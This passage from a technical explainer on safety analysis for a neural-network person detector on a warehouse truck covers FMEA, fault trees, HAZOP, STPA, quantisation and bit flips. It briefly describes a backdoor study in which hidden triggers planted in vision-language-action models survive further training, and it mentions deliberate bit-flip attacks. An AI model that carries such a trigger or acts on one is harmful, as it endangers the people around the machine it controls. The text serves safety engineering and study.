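Analysts have to derive the factor of 20 from the FHA because the data do not contain it. The number remains a judgement, since in the FHA a false alarm can also injure somebody. Developers can build the factor into the loss function or into the decision threshold, the score above which the truck brakes. If one team adjusts the loss function and another adjusts the threshold, they count the factor twice, and the truck brakes for almost anything.

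Most loss functions also do not account for how much time is left. Missing a person is tolerable in the first of the truck's 50 frames in the open aisle, but hardly in any of the five at the rack. Developers can give nearby people more weight in the loss function, but only if the training data include distances.

A threshold that works well on single images can still cause too many false alarms in daily work. If the network raises a false alarm in 0.1% of all frames and the camera delivers 36,000 frames an hour, the truck could stop without reason up to 36 times an hour. The warehouse operator would soon ask for a higher threshold, and the network would then miss more people.

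The developers could instead let the truck brake only after three detections in a row. This filter removes most isolated false alarms and delays braking by 0.2 s, which hardly matters in the open aisle. But if the network detects the worker at the rack in four of the five available frames and misses her in the middle one, it never gets three detections in a row, and the truck brakes too late. The team therefore has to test the threshold and the filter together on whole approaches.

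### Overfitting and misleading cues

Developers who stop training at the right moment can still overfit to the validation set while they tune the settings. Suppose they try 200 versions of the network on a validation set of 1,000 people. Every version has a true miss rate of 2%, so each misses about 20 people, with some variation by chance. If their mistakes were independent, the best version would miss only about 9. The developers would pick that version and report a miss rate of 0.9%, less than half the true rate. Versions trained on the same images make similar mistakes, so the real effect is smaller, but the validation result still tends to understate the chosen version's miss rate, and only the untouched test set gives an unbiased estimate.

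Testing does not reveal that a network relies on a misleading cue if the test set contains the same cue. Suppose 98% of the people in both the training and test images wear orange vests. A network that detects only vests then finds 98% of the people in both sets. In use, it misses every visitor without a vest and triggers braking for a vest on a coat hook. This can happen even when all the labels are correct, because detecting vests is enough to achieve a low loss in training.

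Analysts have to suspect that a network relies on a cue, such as a vest, to detect people before they can test for it. They can then stage each approach twice with the same person in the same place, once with the vest and once without. If the network detects the person only with the vest, they have found the cause and can record more people in ordinary clothes. The same comparison works for other suspected cues, such as a helmet or the pallet jack that most workers push.

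### Compression for the truck's computer

Developers usually train a network on large computers and then have to fit it into a much smaller one. Torc treats the reduced network as a new model, which the team has to validate again. A common way to shrink a network is to store each parameter with 8 bits instead of 32. If the parameters lie between −1 and 1, they can then take only about 255 values, in steps of roughly 0.008, so a parameter of 0.003 is rounded to zero.

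The rounding errors partly cancel, so average accuracy may barely change. People whose scores were already close to the threshold are most at risk. Suppose the original network scores most standing workers above 0.9 and one kneeling worker at 0.54, and compression lowers every score by 0.03. The kneeling worker now scores 0.51. With a threshold of 0.50, the truck still brakes for everybody, and the compressed network passes its test.

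A month later, a different team raises the threshold to 0.53 to reduce false alarms. It tests this change on the original network, which still detects the kneeling worker with a score of 0.54. On the truck, her score is 0.51, so the truck does not brake. Each change is harmless alone. One weakness of FMEA, Barsalou notes, is that it does not consider failures caused by several events together, and this failure would not appear in any single row. The simplest protection is to repeat the staged tests with crouching, kneeling and lying people after every change, using the truck's own computer and the final threshold.

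### Flipped bits

The truck's computer can also change the network by accident. A particle of cosmic radiation or a failing memory cell can flip a bit, turning a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. This is a random hardware failure in the classical sense, and the damage depends mostly on which bit flips. A 32-bit number consists of one bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent, which sets the order of magnitude, and 23 for the digits. A weight, which is a parameter that multiplies an input, might have the value 0.05:

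| Flipped bit | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Last digit | Different by about 0.000000004 |
| Sign | −0.05 |
| Lowest bit of the exponent | 0.1 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | About 1.7 × 10³⁷ |

The first change has no noticeable effect, but the last produces an enormous intermediate result, which can outweigh everything else the network has calculated. Many networks set negative intermediate results to zero, so this one may disappear if it is negative.

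Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) studied single-bit flips in the parameters of 19 image classification networks in *Terminal Brain Damage*. Most of the networks had at least one parameter in which a single flipped bit reduced accuracy by over 90%. The researchers estimated that 40–50% of parameters contain a bit whose flip reduces accuracy by more than 10%. If each of these parameters has exactly one such bit out of 32, between 1.2% and 1.6% of random flips would do this much damage.

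Compressing weights to 8 bits limits the damage from random bit flips. In an 8-bit weight with steps of 0.008, flipping even the most significant bit changes the value by only about 1. Rakin, He and Fan (2019) tested a compressed image classifier in *Bit-Flip Attack* and found that flipping 100 random bits reduced its accuracy by less than 1%. Compression does not protect against an attacker who can write to the memory, because flipping 13 deliberately chosen bits out of 93 million was enough to reduce the accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%.

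Neither experiment measured missed people, so the truck's developers would have to flip bits in their own network and count the misses by posture.

How long the error lasts also matters. An activation is an intermediate result for one image, so a bit flip there affects only one frame and is gone 0.1 s later. In the open aisle, the truck has 49 other frames to detect the person. A flipped bit in a stored weight stays until the computer reloads the network, and can cause errors in all 50 frames. Engineers can use memory that corrects single flips, and have the controller regularly compare a checksum of the weights with the correct one. They can also limit activations to their normal range, which stops a value like 10³⁷ from spreading through the network. Engineers can apply these conventional measures without understanding what the network has learned.

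### Corrupted and badly timed inputs

The network can also receive bad input from other parts of the truck. Schmitt and colleagues list unsynchronised sensors, lost messages and inconsistent data formats. If the truck had a laser scanner whose data arrived 0.2 s after the camera images, the directions measured by the two sensors would differ by 6° when the truck was turning at 30° per second. For a worker 4 m away, that is a sideways error of about 0.4 m, which could make the worker appear to be outside the truck's path.

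The paper recommends buffers and repeated transmission to avoid losing messages while recording training data. This is good advice for that step, but it can be dangerous on a moving truck. If a buffer always holds eight frames, the network works with images that are 0.8 s old. In the FHA, the truck hits a worker at about 1.5 m/s with this delay. When braking depends on an image, the controller should discard old images and use the newest.

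Nagy and colleagues examine interfaces in their subsystem hazard analysis, which follows the FHA and looks for causes inside each subsystem. Their example is a part of the Navy robots' mission planner that sorts a situation into one of five classes by 17 attributes. For every function that counts as AI under their scoring test, they ask six questions about corrupted messages, program interfaces and database queries. The table applies them to a loose camera connector that turns the lower quarter of some images grey:

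| Question | Possible answer for the truck |
|---|---|
| Would the corruption create variations in the data that require more training? | Yes, no training image has a grey band |
| Would the training data have to become much more complex, and would the way of gathering them change? | Yes, they would need bands of different sizes |
| Will the developers consider these variations when they choose the best algorithm? | Yes, they will compare all candidates on damaged images too |
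| Will they need many more training examples? | Yes, perhaps 10,000 |
| Will it be hard to find or create enough of them? | No, a program can add grey bands to existing images |
| Are they confident that the added data represent the real corruption? | Not entirely, since a loose connector may also distort colours |

The last question is the most valuable because artificial damage is easy to produce and easy to get wrong. However, all six questions lead analysts towards more training, which is often the wrong remedy. If the grey band covers a worker lying on the floor, training cannot make her visible, and a network that has learned to tolerate grey bands may even report an empty aisle with high confidence. Before the first question, analysts should therefore ask whether a simple check could recognise the damaged image and brake the truck. Training for damaged input makes sense for faults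 that leave the person visible, such as slight noise.

### Pretrained models

The methods so far assume that the developers trained the network themselves. Many developers now start from a large model that another company trained on a huge collection of images or text, and adapt it with a few thousand examples of their own. In a 2021 example by Nagy and colleagues, a fictional Navy developer considered a similar approach, adding a new layer to an existing image recognition network. In robotics, vision-language-action models take a camera image and an instruction such as "put the box on the shelf" and output movements.

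The company that builds such a model into a truck or robot usually cannot inspect the original training data, so it does not know whether the data include people on warehouse floors, how annotators labelled the data, or which public test images they contain. Of the eleven steps in the machine-learning FMEA, the company controls tuning and all later steps, but it controls the earlier steps only for data it adds itself. The "Step Zero" from 2026 helps because a team can use it to analyse the hazards of the whole robot without knowing anything about the model's origin.

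Adapting a model does not reliably remove what it learned before. Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) planted a hidden trigger in vision-language-action models in *BadVLA*. The models performed their normal tasks about as well as before but misbehaved almost every time the trigger appeared, and the trigger still worked after further training. Because the researchers built in the fault deliberately, the experiment does not show how common such faults are in models on the market.

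Suppose the truck's developers use a pretrained model and add a row for "the original training data contain mislabelled people". The severity score is 10, and the detection score is also 10 because the developers cannot look at the data. The action priority is then high unless the occurrence score is 1. That score is reserved for failures that cannot happen, which the developers cannot claim about a process they have not seen. They therefore have to act or write a strong justification.

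The supplier's documents can support a justification, but the developers' own tests are better evidence. The developers record the 299 staged approaches themselves, so the original training data cannot contain the same images. For faults that such tests do not find, the developers can add a safeguard that works without the model, such as the laser scanner. A second network that started from the same pretrained model would be a weaker safeguard, because both networks could miss the same worker.

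## Tracing an error source to a hazard

A thorough search of the data, training and hardware of the truck's network could easily find several hundred error sources, most of which will never hurt anyone. To find those that could, analysts trace each one through the steps that could lead to an injury and look for anything that would interrupt the sequence.

### The chain, link by link

Assume that workers occasionally lie down in an aisle to fetch a part that has rolled under a rack, and that the training data contain nobody in this posture. The chain then has six links:

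| Link | On the truck | Ways to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Error source | The training data contain nobody lying on the floor | Stage and record such scenes |
| Functional insufficiency | The network is bad at detecting people who lie down | Retrain it and test this posture separately |
| Triggering condition | A worker lies down in the aisle to reach under a rack | Hang a long-handled gripper on every rack, or close the aisle first |
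| Output error | The network reports an empty aisle in frame after frame | Treat anything that does not look like bare floor as an obstacle |
| Hazardous state | The truck drives towards her without braking | Let a laser scanner stop the truck |
| Harm | The truck crushes her | Drive slowly enough for a contact bumper to stop the truck |

Each remedy near the start of the chain addresses few error sources. Adding training images of people lying down does not help the network detect a worker in black clothes, nor does it repair a network damaged by a flipped bit. A laser scanner stops the truck in all of these cases, as long as its beam meets the person, so one remedy near the end of the chain can make many rows of an FMEA less urgent. But the scanner has its own limits, which analysts have to examine as carefully as the network's. Breaking the chain in at least two independent places is sensible.

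The choice of remedy also depends on the type of insufficiency. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the two types in ISO 21448 as incomplete requirements and technical limitations. If nobody wrote down that the truck must detect people on the floor, the requirement is incomplete, and the developers have to correct it before they record anything. If the requirement exists and the network still misses these people, the insufficiency is a technical limitation, and the developers need better data, a better network or another sensor. The output error is the same in both cases, so analysts have to read the requirements to determine the type.

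### The causal model in ISO/PAS 8800

The car industry's specification for AI, ISO/PAS 8800 *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also contains a causal model. It comprises a cause-and-effect chain, classes of root causes and a classification of errors by their impact on safety. UL Solutions, a testing and certification company, illustrates the chain with a car whose AI model was trained on data that lack a certain kind of animal because the specification was insufficient. When this animal appears on the road, which is the triggering condition, the AI model misses or misclassifies it, and the car may hit it.

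The links match the truck's up to the output error. For the rest of the chain, engineers have to use ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, because ISO leaves hazard and risk analysis to the work on the whole vehicle under those standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises this division. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component, but according to the paper, nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves and may ask a human to take over. The truck has the same problem, because the 1% limit in its data requirement is still an assumption.

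The chain can also start from experience. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that developers should derive safety requirements partly from insufficiencies discovered in operation. If the truck nearly hits somebody, developers start with the output error and work back to its source. ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026, so details of the model may still change.

### What decides whether an error source matters

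Suppose two networks each detect 90% of the people across all frames. One suffers from sensor noise, which changes from frame to frame, so it misses every person in a random 10% of frames. The other has a gap in its training data, so it misses one person in ten in every frame they appear in and always detects everybody else.

In the open aisle, the noisy network fails to detect a worker only if it misses them in all 50 frames, which has a probability of 0.1⁵⁰ and never happens in practice. At the rack, it has only five frames, so the probability is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The network with the data gap fails to detect 100 out of 1,000 people in either place. Developers who count correct frames would give the two networks the same score.

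Noise is this harmless only if a single detection is enough to trigger the brakes. If the truck waits for three detections in a row, these can be complete after the third, fourth or fifth frame at the rack, and the noisy network fails in

1 − 0.9³ × (1 + 2 × 0.1) ≈ 12.5%

of the approaches. The misses also have to be independent. Dirt on the lens blurs the same part of every frame, so it can hide a worker throughout an approach, much as a data gap does. Analysts should therefore ask of every error source whether it changes between frames.

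Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, calculated the effect of persistence for a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at 15 m/s. If the car stops braking for 2.39 s at the worst moment, it crashes at 6 m/s. In another example, two separate interruptions totaling 4 s lead to the same impact speed, because the car can brake harder between them and make up for part of the lost time.

They then tested real driving software in a simulator by deleting its detections of the stopped vehicle for several frames in a row. The car had no collisions in 100 runs with 23 frames missing, but it crashed in 17% of runs with 24 missing and in every run with 27. Their simplified model had predicted that up to 16 missing frames were safe, which was too cautious, mainly because it assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as possible during the gap. These limits apply to one car in one situation.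 If one detection is enough, the truck can safely miss a person in 49 frames in the open aisle but in only four at the rack.

A persistent error is still harmless in places such as the charging station. To separate dangerous situations from harmless ones, Czarnecki and Kuwajima ask whether a condition affects the sensor's input and whether it affects the harm. For the truck, the colour of a worker's vest changes only the camera image, and the weight of the load changes only the stopping distance. A worker lying on the floor affects both the input and the harm, because she is an unusual input for the network and cannot get out of the way quickly. Analysts should start with such conditions because they make an error and an injury more likely at the same time.

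Other parts of the truck can detect some errors, such as a dark camera image, but they cannot distinguish a false report of an empty aisle from a true one. That requires a device with its own information about the aisle.

From here on, we assume that the truck has the laser scanner for this purpose, with its beam 40 cm above the floor so that scraps of packaging do not stop the truck. The beam hits a kneeling worker but passes over one lying flat. Lying flat is a common cause, meaning one condition that defeats two safeguards at once, even though the network and the scanner share no parts or software.

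### Hazard contribution modes

An output can also contribute to a hazard without being wrong. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, classify outputs by whether they are accurate and whether the developers expected them. An expected output matches the performance that the developers required and observed during validation. An accurate output is close enough to the correct label, or to the best action according to the goal the developers set in training. This gives four modes:

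| Mode | Example from the paper | Example from the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A car correctly measures its distance to lane markings that are no longer valid, and leaves its lane | The network correctly detects a worker, the truck brakes hard, and cartons fall on her colleague |
| Expected with error | Sensor errors that the developers did not allow for make the edge of the lane seem too far away | The network places a worker 30 cm to the side, as it did in testing, and the controller treats her as outside the truck's path |
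| Unexpected and accurate | An unmanned aircraft banks left to avoid a collision, as it learned to do, while the other aircraft banks right as the rules require | During a fire alarm, the network correctly detects the people in the aisle, and the truck stops in front of the emergency exit |
| Unexpected with error | A car misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background | The network misses a worker lying on the floor |

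Engineers doing an FMEA ask how a component can fail, so they may overlook the two modes in which its output is accurate. In the carton example, a better detector does not help. The developers have to secure the load or let the truck brake more gently when the worker is far away. Smith and colleagues set separate limits for accuracy and safety, so an output can meet the accuracy target and still cross the safety threshold, or miss the target without endangering anyone.

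Distinguishing expected from unexpected outputs helps developers choose a remedy. Smith and colleagues suggest dealing with expected modes mainly during development, by including the known dangerous conditions in the training data, loss function and tests. They attribute unexpected modes in particular to insufficient validation and to differences between the training data and actual use. Developers cannot prepare for every such case, so they also need safeguards in operation, such as a monitor or a second, different implementation of the function.

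However, this distinction depends on what the developers know. They expect the network to miss a worker on the floor only after a data hazard analysis draws attention to this posture, although the network has not changed. Analysts should therefore revisit the classification whenever they learn something new about the network.

Smith and colleagues do not claim that their list of causes and remedies is complete, and they tested the modes only on invented examples. They also leave out how components interact, which analysts need to know when a scanner can compensate for the network's mistake.

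### Fault trees with insufficiencies

A fault tree has a hazard at the top and its causes below. Engineers join the causes with OR if any one of them is enough to produce the hazard, and with AND if all of them have to occur together. The lowest entries are traditionally faults, such as a broken cable. A neural network that fails to detect a worker does not fit this scheme well, because nothing in it has broken.

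In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, Marc Zeller of Siemens adds a second type of entry alongside faults, the deficiency, which combines a functional insufficiency with its triggering condition. In his component fault and deficiency trees, each component has a small tree with marked points where errors enter and leave. Engineers connect these trees the same way the components are connected. Different experts can build the trees for the network, the brakes and the scanner, and reuse them in another vehicle.

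Zeller tried the method on a small rover that uses ultrasonic sensors and a pedestrian-detecting neural network to avoid collisions. The engineers analysed two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop, and built a tree element for each component, working back from the actuators to the sensors. He concludes that the method is feasible and that it shows where safeguards are missing.

The tree for a collision of the warehouse truck could look like this. It assumes that a person is in the truck's path and leaves out several faults to keep it short:

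- The truck does not brake in time if
  - the brakes do not respond (fault), OR
  - the network AND the scanner both fail to order braking.
    - The network gives no order if
      - a loose connector greys out the lower part of the image (fault), OR
      - the network is bad at detecting people close to the floor (insufficiency) AND the person is kneeling or lying down (triggering condition).
    - The scanner gives no order if
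      - it has broken down (fault), OR
      - its beam runs 40 cm above the floor (insufficiency) AND the person is lying down (triggering condition).

From this tree, engineers can derive the minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of entries that is enough to cause the event at the top, and from which they cannot remove any entry without preventing that event. The truck's tree has six:

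| Minimal cut set | Already true of every truck | What still has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes do not respond | Nothing | The brakes fail |
| Loose connector, broken scanner | Nothing | Both devices fail |
| Loose connector, high beam, person lying down | High beam | The connector comes loose and somebody lies down |
| Weak network, person kneeling, broken scanner | Weak network | The scanner breaks and somebody kneels |
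| Weak network, person lying down, broken scanner | Weak network | The scanner breaks and somebody lies down |
| Weak network, high beam, person lying down | Weak network and high beam | Somebody lies down |

It would be a mistake to treat the combination of the weak network, the high beam and a person lying down as less urgent because it has three entries. Engineers often rank longer cut sets lower because more things have to go wrong, but two of these entries are permanent features of the design. The only other condition is a worker lying down. The network still detects some of these workers, so the truck will not hit all of them, but a collision can happen without any part breaking.

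Merging each insufficiency with its triggering condition into a single deficiency can hide this problem. The same cut set then consists of "network misses a person lying down" and "scanner misses a person lying down". These look like two separate failures, so somebody may multiply their probabilities as if they were independent. Zeller himself asks whether merging is always appropriate and finds separate entries more suitable in some cases. Separate entries are certainly better when two deficiencies share a triggering condition.

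The developers could add a second scanner beam 15 cm above the floor, which would remove both cut sets that contain the high beam. Each of the other four cut sets requires a hardware fault, which engineers have long experience preventing. Retraining the network is also worthwhile, but it would probably only reduce the weakness.

The second beam makes another hazard, unnecessary hard braking, more likely, because a beam close to the floor will stop the truck for more scraps of packaging. In the fault tree for this hazard, the network and the scanner sit under an OR gate, since either can stop the truck on its own. Analysts therefore have to draw a tree for each hazard before they approve a new safeguard. Zeller notes that different situations can also lead to different hazards, and that adding them all makes the model more complex. He also had no method yet for quantifying deficiencies.

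Czarnecki and Kuwajima include time in the tree by making each entry a pattern of errors, such as a detector missing a stopped car in at least 24 of 56 frames. They start with the vehicle's dangerous behaviour and work out which errors in each component's input would produce it. This is feasible for the planner and the tracking software because engineers can read their rules. For the neural network, Czarnecki and Kuwajima instead measure how often the dangerous pattern occurs in tests. Replacing "the network gives no order" with "the network misses the person in all five frames at the rack" would improve the truck's tree in the same way.

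### Hierarchical HAZOP for learning-enabled systems

A fault tree contains only causes that the analysts have already thought of, and a HAZOP can help them find more. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) extends HAZOP to a model's development and inner structure. The resulting method, HILLS, has three levels. The system level covers hardware, users and the flow of data. The development level covers steps such as collecting and labelling data, and the innermost level covers the layers of the network.

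In their case study, an underwater robot has to find a dock and steer into it, using a neural network to locate the dock in camera images. The analysts went through the parts of each level with guide words. Their tables include these entries:

| Level | Deviation | Consequence | Cause | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | No data flow from the camera to the network | The robot drifts off course | The sensor briefly delivers nothing | Acoustic guidance as a second source |
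| Development | Wrong label | The network becomes less accurate | An annotator makes a mistake | Check the labels |
| Inside the network | Wrong extraction of image features | Wrong outputs | Unsuitable settings | Use explanation methods to find the responsible layer |

Qi and colleagues call problems below the system level latent hazards, because a wrong label cannot damage the robot until it affects the robot's behaviour. They also adapted the guide words, using "less" for the amount of data and adding words such as "invalid", "incapable" for data that nobody can label, and "perturbed" for data that an attacker has changed. Teams can skip the innermost level if they have already dealt with all hazards at the levels above.

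The development level is the most useful addition for the truck. At the system level, analysts would find that the network can miss a worker, but they would not ask how annotators label people on the floor. The innermost level is less convincing. One entry there lists too few layers as the cause of wrong outputs and more layers as the remedy. This is general advice for building networks and does not lead to a particular hazard.

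The connections between levels are also weak. Qi and colleagues propose looking for deviations with the same or related guide words. This works for the robot when "no" camera data leads to "no" position for the dock. But on the truck, a "wrong" label can lead to "no" detection, which a search for matching words could miss. They admit that their approach works only in the ideal case of identical guide words. They also sketch a network of probabilities to connect the levels, but its numbers are illustrative.

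They also suggest that a hazard may deserve priority if it appears in several parts of the analysis, as the robot's erratic course does. This count depends partly on how finely the team divided the system, so it is a poor substitute for judging each path. The paper does not compare its findings with those of an ordinary HAZOP on the same robot, so it is unclear how much the extra levels add. Teams can still use the three levels to find causes and then write out each chain from error source to harm instead of relying on matching words.

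### Does anyone need to know which training image caused an error?

Naming an individual training image as the start of one of these chains would be largely guesswork. All 100,000 images changed the same parameters, so developers generally cannot identify the one that makes the network miss a worker. They rarely need to, because they repair a network by adding, relabelling or removing classes of images, and they can test which class to change.

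If the analysts suspect that the network misses workers on the floor because the training data contain no images of them, the developers can test this with the same training runs they use to determine how many such images the network needs. If the misses fall sharply only when the images are included, their absence was a cause. This establishes the link for a class of images without the need to explain individual outputs.

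To know what to test, the developers must first find out what the missed people have in common. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022) describes a method that automates part of this work. The method groups real images on which a network failed by their shared characteristics. For each group, a search program generates similar images in a simulator, some that the network gets wrong and some that it gets right. Another program compares the two sets and derives a rule describing the simulator settings under which the network fails. For the truck, such a rule might be "height of the person below 50 cm and distance above 6 m".

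This describes the triggering condition. To find the error source, the developers still have to search the training data for people below 50 cm. The method also needs a simulator that can produce similar images, and it cannot find a group of failures if the real test images contain none.

Some failures are hard to classify. Wan (2025), in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, notes that there is no mature method for systematically identifying triggering conditions. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that identifying them may be neither feasible nor necessary. A network may miss an object because of its surroundings or a noise pattern that nobody can describe, and it can be impossible to change only that condition in an image. They would instead divide the operating conditions into groups, measure how often dangerous error patterns occur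 in each, and combine the results, weighted by how common each group is.

This is a good answer as long as the groups separate the dangerous cases from the rest. If the truck's developers group their tests only by lighting, every group can pass even though the network misses workers on the floor. Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept that lists of known triggering conditions can help form the groups. Analysts therefore still need to suspect that posture matters, but they do not have to prove why the network misses a particular worker.

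There are also methods that attribute an output to individual training images. The most direct one is to remove an image, train the network again and compare the outputs. If one training run takes a day, doing this for all 100,000 images would take about 274 years. A common approximation, known as an influence function, estimates the result without retraining. Removing training image j changes the loss on a test image by roughly

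(1/N) · gᵀ H⁻¹ gⱼ,

where N is the number of training images, g is the gradient of the loss on the test image, and gⱼ is the gradient of the loss on the training image. A gradient describes how the loss changes when each parameter changes slightly. The matrix H describes the curvature of the average loss. For a network with 10 million parameters, H has 10¹⁴ entries, so programs have to approximate it as well. The formula also assumes that training has reached a clear minimum of the loss, which is often only roughly true of large networks.

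Such a ranking can still help developers find wrong labels. If the network misses a crouching worker, and the images that contributed most to the miss show crouching people without boxes, the developers know what to correct. They should then confirm the finding by relabelling the whole class and training again, because removing one bad image out of a hundred may change almost nothing. With a pretrained model, they usually cannot rank the original training data.

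Attribution is least helpful in the case of the worker on the floor. A program can rank only existing images, and this error occurred because nobody recorded images of that situation. The program may return pictures of empty aisles or of cartons on the floor. An experienced analyst could take these as a hint, but she would still have to work out what is missing.

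## Analysing the control loop around an AI component

Every branch of the truck's fault tree ends in something broken or inadequate, but the truck can also injure somebody while all its parts meet their specifications. Suppose the controller restarts the truck after a stop once nobody has been in its path for 2 seconds. A worker sees the truck waiting for her and steps into the gap between it and a rack. The network correctly reports a clear path, the scanner detects nothing ahead, and the controller starts the truck. As the truck turns into the next aisle, its rear swings out and crushes her against the rack.

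An FMEA of the individual parts could easily miss this hazard too, because the network's output was accurate. The designers gave no part the task of keeping people out of the area that the rear sweeps.

STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) is a method for finding such gaps. It builds on STAMP, an accident model by Nancy Leveson that treats safety as a control problem. People and machines keep a system within safe limits by giving commands and checking the results. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate, whether because a part has broken or for some other reason.

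### The four steps

Most descriptions of STPA have four steps, but *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) counts deriving safety requirements as a fifth.

The analysts begin with losses and hazards. For the truck, the losses could be an injured person, damaged goods and a missed delivery. A hazard is again a state of the whole system, such as "the truck moves while a person is in the area it is about to sweep". Analysts usually need fewer than a dozen hazards, and they negate each one to get a constraint, such as "the truck shall not move while a person is in the area it is about to sweep". This wording covers the rear of the truck, which "a person in the truck's path" does not.

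Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. Each controller gives commands, which STPA calls control actions, and receives feedback. It also has a process model, meaning its information about the current state of whatever it controls. For a person, this is her mental picture of the situation. Assume that a supervisor in an office can release a stopped truck remotely. The structure then looks like this:

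| Controller | Control actions | What it controls | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse manager | Sets aisle rules, trains staff | Supervisor and workers | Reports of accidents and near misses |
| Supervisor | Stops or releases a truck | The truck's controller | Camera picture with the network's boxes |
| The truck's controller | Drives, steers, brakes | Motor, steering and brakes | Network's detections, scanner signal, wheel speed |

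The last row contains no feedback about the space beside the truck, and an attentive analyst may notice this before going any further.

In the third step, the analysts go through every control action and ask when it would be unsafe. There are four ways:

| Way | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The controller does not brake when a worker is in the truck's path |
| Given | The controller brakes hard with an unstable load while a worker walks beside the truck |
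| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The controller brakes only when the worker is less than 3 m ahead |
| Lasts too long or ends too soon | The controller releases the brakes while a worker is still in the area the truck will sweep |

The table resembles the guide-word table for the network's output, but it covers commands. Analysts can fill in the same table for the supervisor. Each entry needs to include the context, because releasing the brakes is dangerous only when somebody is in the way.

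Finally, the analysts look for loss scenarios by asking why a controller might give an unsafe command and why a correct command might not have the intended effect. In the accident with the rear, the controller released the brakes because no sensor covered the side of the truck. An example of the second kind would be a truck that slides on a wet floor even though the controller brakes in time. *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) lists 21 things that can go wrong in a control loop, including commands that never reach the actuator and feedback that the controller misinterprets. The list is a useful prompt for this step, where analysts otherwise depend mostly on their own experience.

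### An AI component as controller or as source of feedback

The truck's network supplies feedback to the controller, not commands, so its errors become dangerous by making the controller's process model wrong. For example, it may report an empty aisle while a worker is lying in it. Less obviously, a correct report can have the same effect. In a dark aisle, the network may correctly report that it has detected nobody, and the controller then treats this as proof that nobody is there. A separate output for "image too dark to judge" would prevent this misinterpretation, but a better network would not.

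An AI component can also be the controller, such as a planner that has learned to choose the truck's speed. Typical loss scenarios then start in training. If the developers rewarded fast deliveries but forgot to penalise passing close to people, the planner gives unsafe commands even though training succeeded. Other scenarios involve a second controller. For example, if the scanner holds the truck still while the planner keeps commanding full speed, the truck lurches forward when the obstacle moves away and the scanner releases it.

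In STPA, analysts normally examine a controller's process model and its decision rule separately. A neural network holds both in the same parameters, so analysts usually cannot tell whether a bad command came from a wrong process model or a bad decision rule. They can still examine the network's inputs, its training objective, and the limits that other components place on its commands.

Problems can begin even further from the model. Crombie and Byrne of the Aerospace Corporation analysed a system that searches managers' weekly reports for risks affecting several customers. One language model picks out negative paragraphs, another compares them across customers, and people review the matches. The first hazard they list is that managers do not write down anything negative, in which case even the best model would find nothing.

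They drew 13 control loops and derived 69 loss scenarios that lead to unsafe control actions, plus 86 in which something goes wrong after the command. Of the 69, they attribute 19 to flawed process models and 25 to inadequate feedback. Another 39 come from applying the same three causes to each of the 13 loops. These figures add up to 83, so either the categories overlap or one of the numbers is wrong. The number of scenarios is a poor measure of what the analysis achieved, because analysts can generate many of them mechanically. They also propose more than 100 countermeasures, including monitoring the model's input and choosing suitable training data, two measures that experienced developers would probably have proposed without STPA.

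### A supervisor who trusts a wrong output

Assume that releasing the truck makes its controller ignore the scanner for the next 3 m, so that the truck can push through loose plastic film. The truck stops because the scanner has detected something. The supervisor opens the camera picture, which is dim and shows no box marking a person. She has released trucks stopped by film 30 times this week, so she presses the button, and the truck drives into a kneeling worker.

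The scanner worked, and the designers had installed it because it does not depend on the network. The release button removes this independence, because the supervisor decides whether to press it partly from the network's output. If the network misses a person, both safeguards can fail. The fault tree did not contain this combination because it covered only the parts on the truck.

Charnetzki (2025) lists similar scenarios for a language model that answers questions with the help of retrieved documents. A bad answer can go undetected, the user can be unable to correct it, and the user can rely on the system too much or too little. These scenarios need different remedies. For an undetected error, the truck's designers could hide the network's boxes until the supervisor has entered what she sees. If she notices the worker but has already pressed the button, a better display doesn't help, and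 the truck should move slowly enough after a release for its bumper to stop it. Relying on the system too little is also dangerous, because a supervisor who has learned to ignore the network's false alarms may ignore a correct one. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) applies STPA more generally to such combinations of people and AI, to help risk managers find ways they could lose control of a system.

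### Extending STPA into development

Qi, Dong and colleagues asked whether STPA needs changes for systems with machine learning. They found 144 papers through a keyword search and kept 31 that combined the two subjects. About a third of these concern self-driving vehicles. In 17 of the 31, the researchers modified STPA or combined it with another method, such as fault trees. Most analyses produced only safety requirements, but a few also produced test cases or architecture changes.

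The survey identifies two gaps in the 31 papers. Only two papers modelled development as well as operation, so the others had no place in their diagrams for decisions about data or training. None of the 31 looked inside a model, because the smallest unit they analysed was a whole component.

Qi and colleagues propose an extended version, DeepSTPA, to fill both gaps. It adds control loops for data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, with the developers as controllers. It also divides the model into layers and treats the data passing between them as control actions. Analysts use additional prompts under the heading "given", such as "incomplete", which are similar to the adapted guide words of HILLS, the hierarchical HAZOP.

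The case study is an emergency brake for cars that learns by reinforcement learning, meaning that it tries out actions in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties. The paper describes five unsafe control actions:

- The developers design an incomplete reward function.
- The developers choose wrong settings for the training.
- The emergency brake does not give the correct signal.
- A layer of the network examines the image too coarsely and loses information.
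- The network's estimate of an action's future reward differs from the true value.

The entry about the reward function is the most useful. If a developer penalises collisions but forgets a secondary goal, the brake will neglect that goal, and an analyst can check for such omissions before training starts. The entries about layers describe why the brake might give a wrong signal, so they belong among the loss scenarios. Like the innermost level of HILLS, they lead only to general advice, such as adding varied data and replaying earlier experiences.

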